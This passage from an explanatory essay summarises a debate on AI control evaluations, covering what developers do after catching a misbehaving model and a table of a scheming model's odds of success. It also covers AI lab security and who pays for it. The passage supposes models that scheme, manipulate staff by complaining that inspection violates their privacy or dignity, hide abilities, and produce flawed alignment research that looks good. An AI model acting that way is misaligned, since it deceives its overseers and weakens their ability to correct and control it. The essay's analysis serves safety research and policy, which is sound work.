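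Another disagreement was about what happens after a developer catches a model misbehaving. Greenblatt pointed out that a control evaluation has to make some assumption about this. At one extreme, nothing happens and the model can keep trying, and at the other, the developer wins by catching the model once. Greenblatt considered both unrealistic and expected something in between. Habryka doubted that catching a model would change much, because the evidence would rarely be conclusive and commercial pressure would push companies to continue.

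This assumption makes a large difference to the danger. Take a model that has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 9 per cent chance of discovery on each independent attempt, and suppose that it doesn't change when the developer discovers an attempt:

| Discoveries before the developer stops using the model | Chance that the model succeeds first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent |
| 5 | 41 per cent |
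| 20 | 88 per cent |

If Habryka is right about commercial pressure, an evaluation that assumes a shutdown the first time a model is caught isn't conservative, however clever a planner it assumes. A company could address this by committing in advance to what it will do when it catches a model. Greenblatt thought that continuing with obviously scheming models would be dubious for both safety and moral reasons, but that developers might have to.

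Habryka warned that a hostile model could manipulate the developer's staff, a danger that Redwood's assumptions do not include. For example, it might set employees against each other by complaining to testers that inspecting it violates its privacy or dignity. Greenblatt suggested a separate welfare department to hear a model's preferences, so that staff could treat arguments against safety measures as a warning sign. The company could also plant suspicious outputs in about 1 per cent of employees' conversations with AI and check whether employees report them. Greenblatt thought this would be fairly straightforward technically but possibly hard institutionally.

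Habryka objected partly that control is aimed at the wrong problem. Companies might use it mainly to get more AI research out of untrustworthy models, which would leave less time to make later models safe. Habryka also said that nobody had a concrete plan for using slightly superhuman models to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that fit human values. Greenblatt agreed that developers need such a plan, but saw the danger of faster AI research as a reason work on control might do net harm, not as a reason for a company to run its models without control.

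Greenblatt noted that training a reluctant model would produce work that "looks good" but might not be good. A model could therefore pass a control evaluation that counts hidden flaws in code and still produce alignment research that is wrong in ways nobody notices. Developers who rely on that research for the next, more powerful model would be in danger even if the first model never tried to harm them.

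Habryka and Greenblatt were closer on the most cautious option than their argument suggests. Greenblatt thought it would probably be better to restrict the growth of AI models severely and immediately, if that were feasible. Greenblatt's case for control, like Shlegeris's, is therefore partly a judgement about what companies and governments will agree to do.

### Facts, costs and who bears the risk

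Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the Central Intelligence Agency would attack strategically important AI systems, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Repeated exercises would show whether to believe the RAND experts who said SL3 stops states or those who said nothing does. The government would probably keep the results secret, though. In control, researchers can train models to hide an ability and then measure how much training brings it out, although such experiments can't settle what much more capable models will do. Greenblatt cited early results suggesting that about 30 slips by the model might be enough, rather than 1,000.

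Other disputes are about the burden of security measures, such as how much a limit on outgoing data would hinder researchers. Companies could fairly easily try the limit on one team and publish the results, but they have less reason to do so if the results might lead a regulator to require the limit everywhere.

People who agree on all the facts and costs can still disagree about how cautious a company should be, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. Nevo gives this as one reason why the market will not produce enough security. For example, a measure might cost $1 billion a year and lower the yearly chance of a theft from 4 to 2 per cent, where a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The measure would save the company an average of $0.2 billion a year, which is less than it costs, but it would save society as a whole $2.2 billion, more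 than twice the cost.

A company may judge the attacker correctly and still decline the measure, so a better description of the adversary would not change its decision. Someone has to either make the company pay for the risk to others, as Neuberger wants, or pay for the protection on its behalf. Nevo favours the second approach for the most secure data centres. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. Taxpayers would then pay much of the cost of defending against the strongest states.
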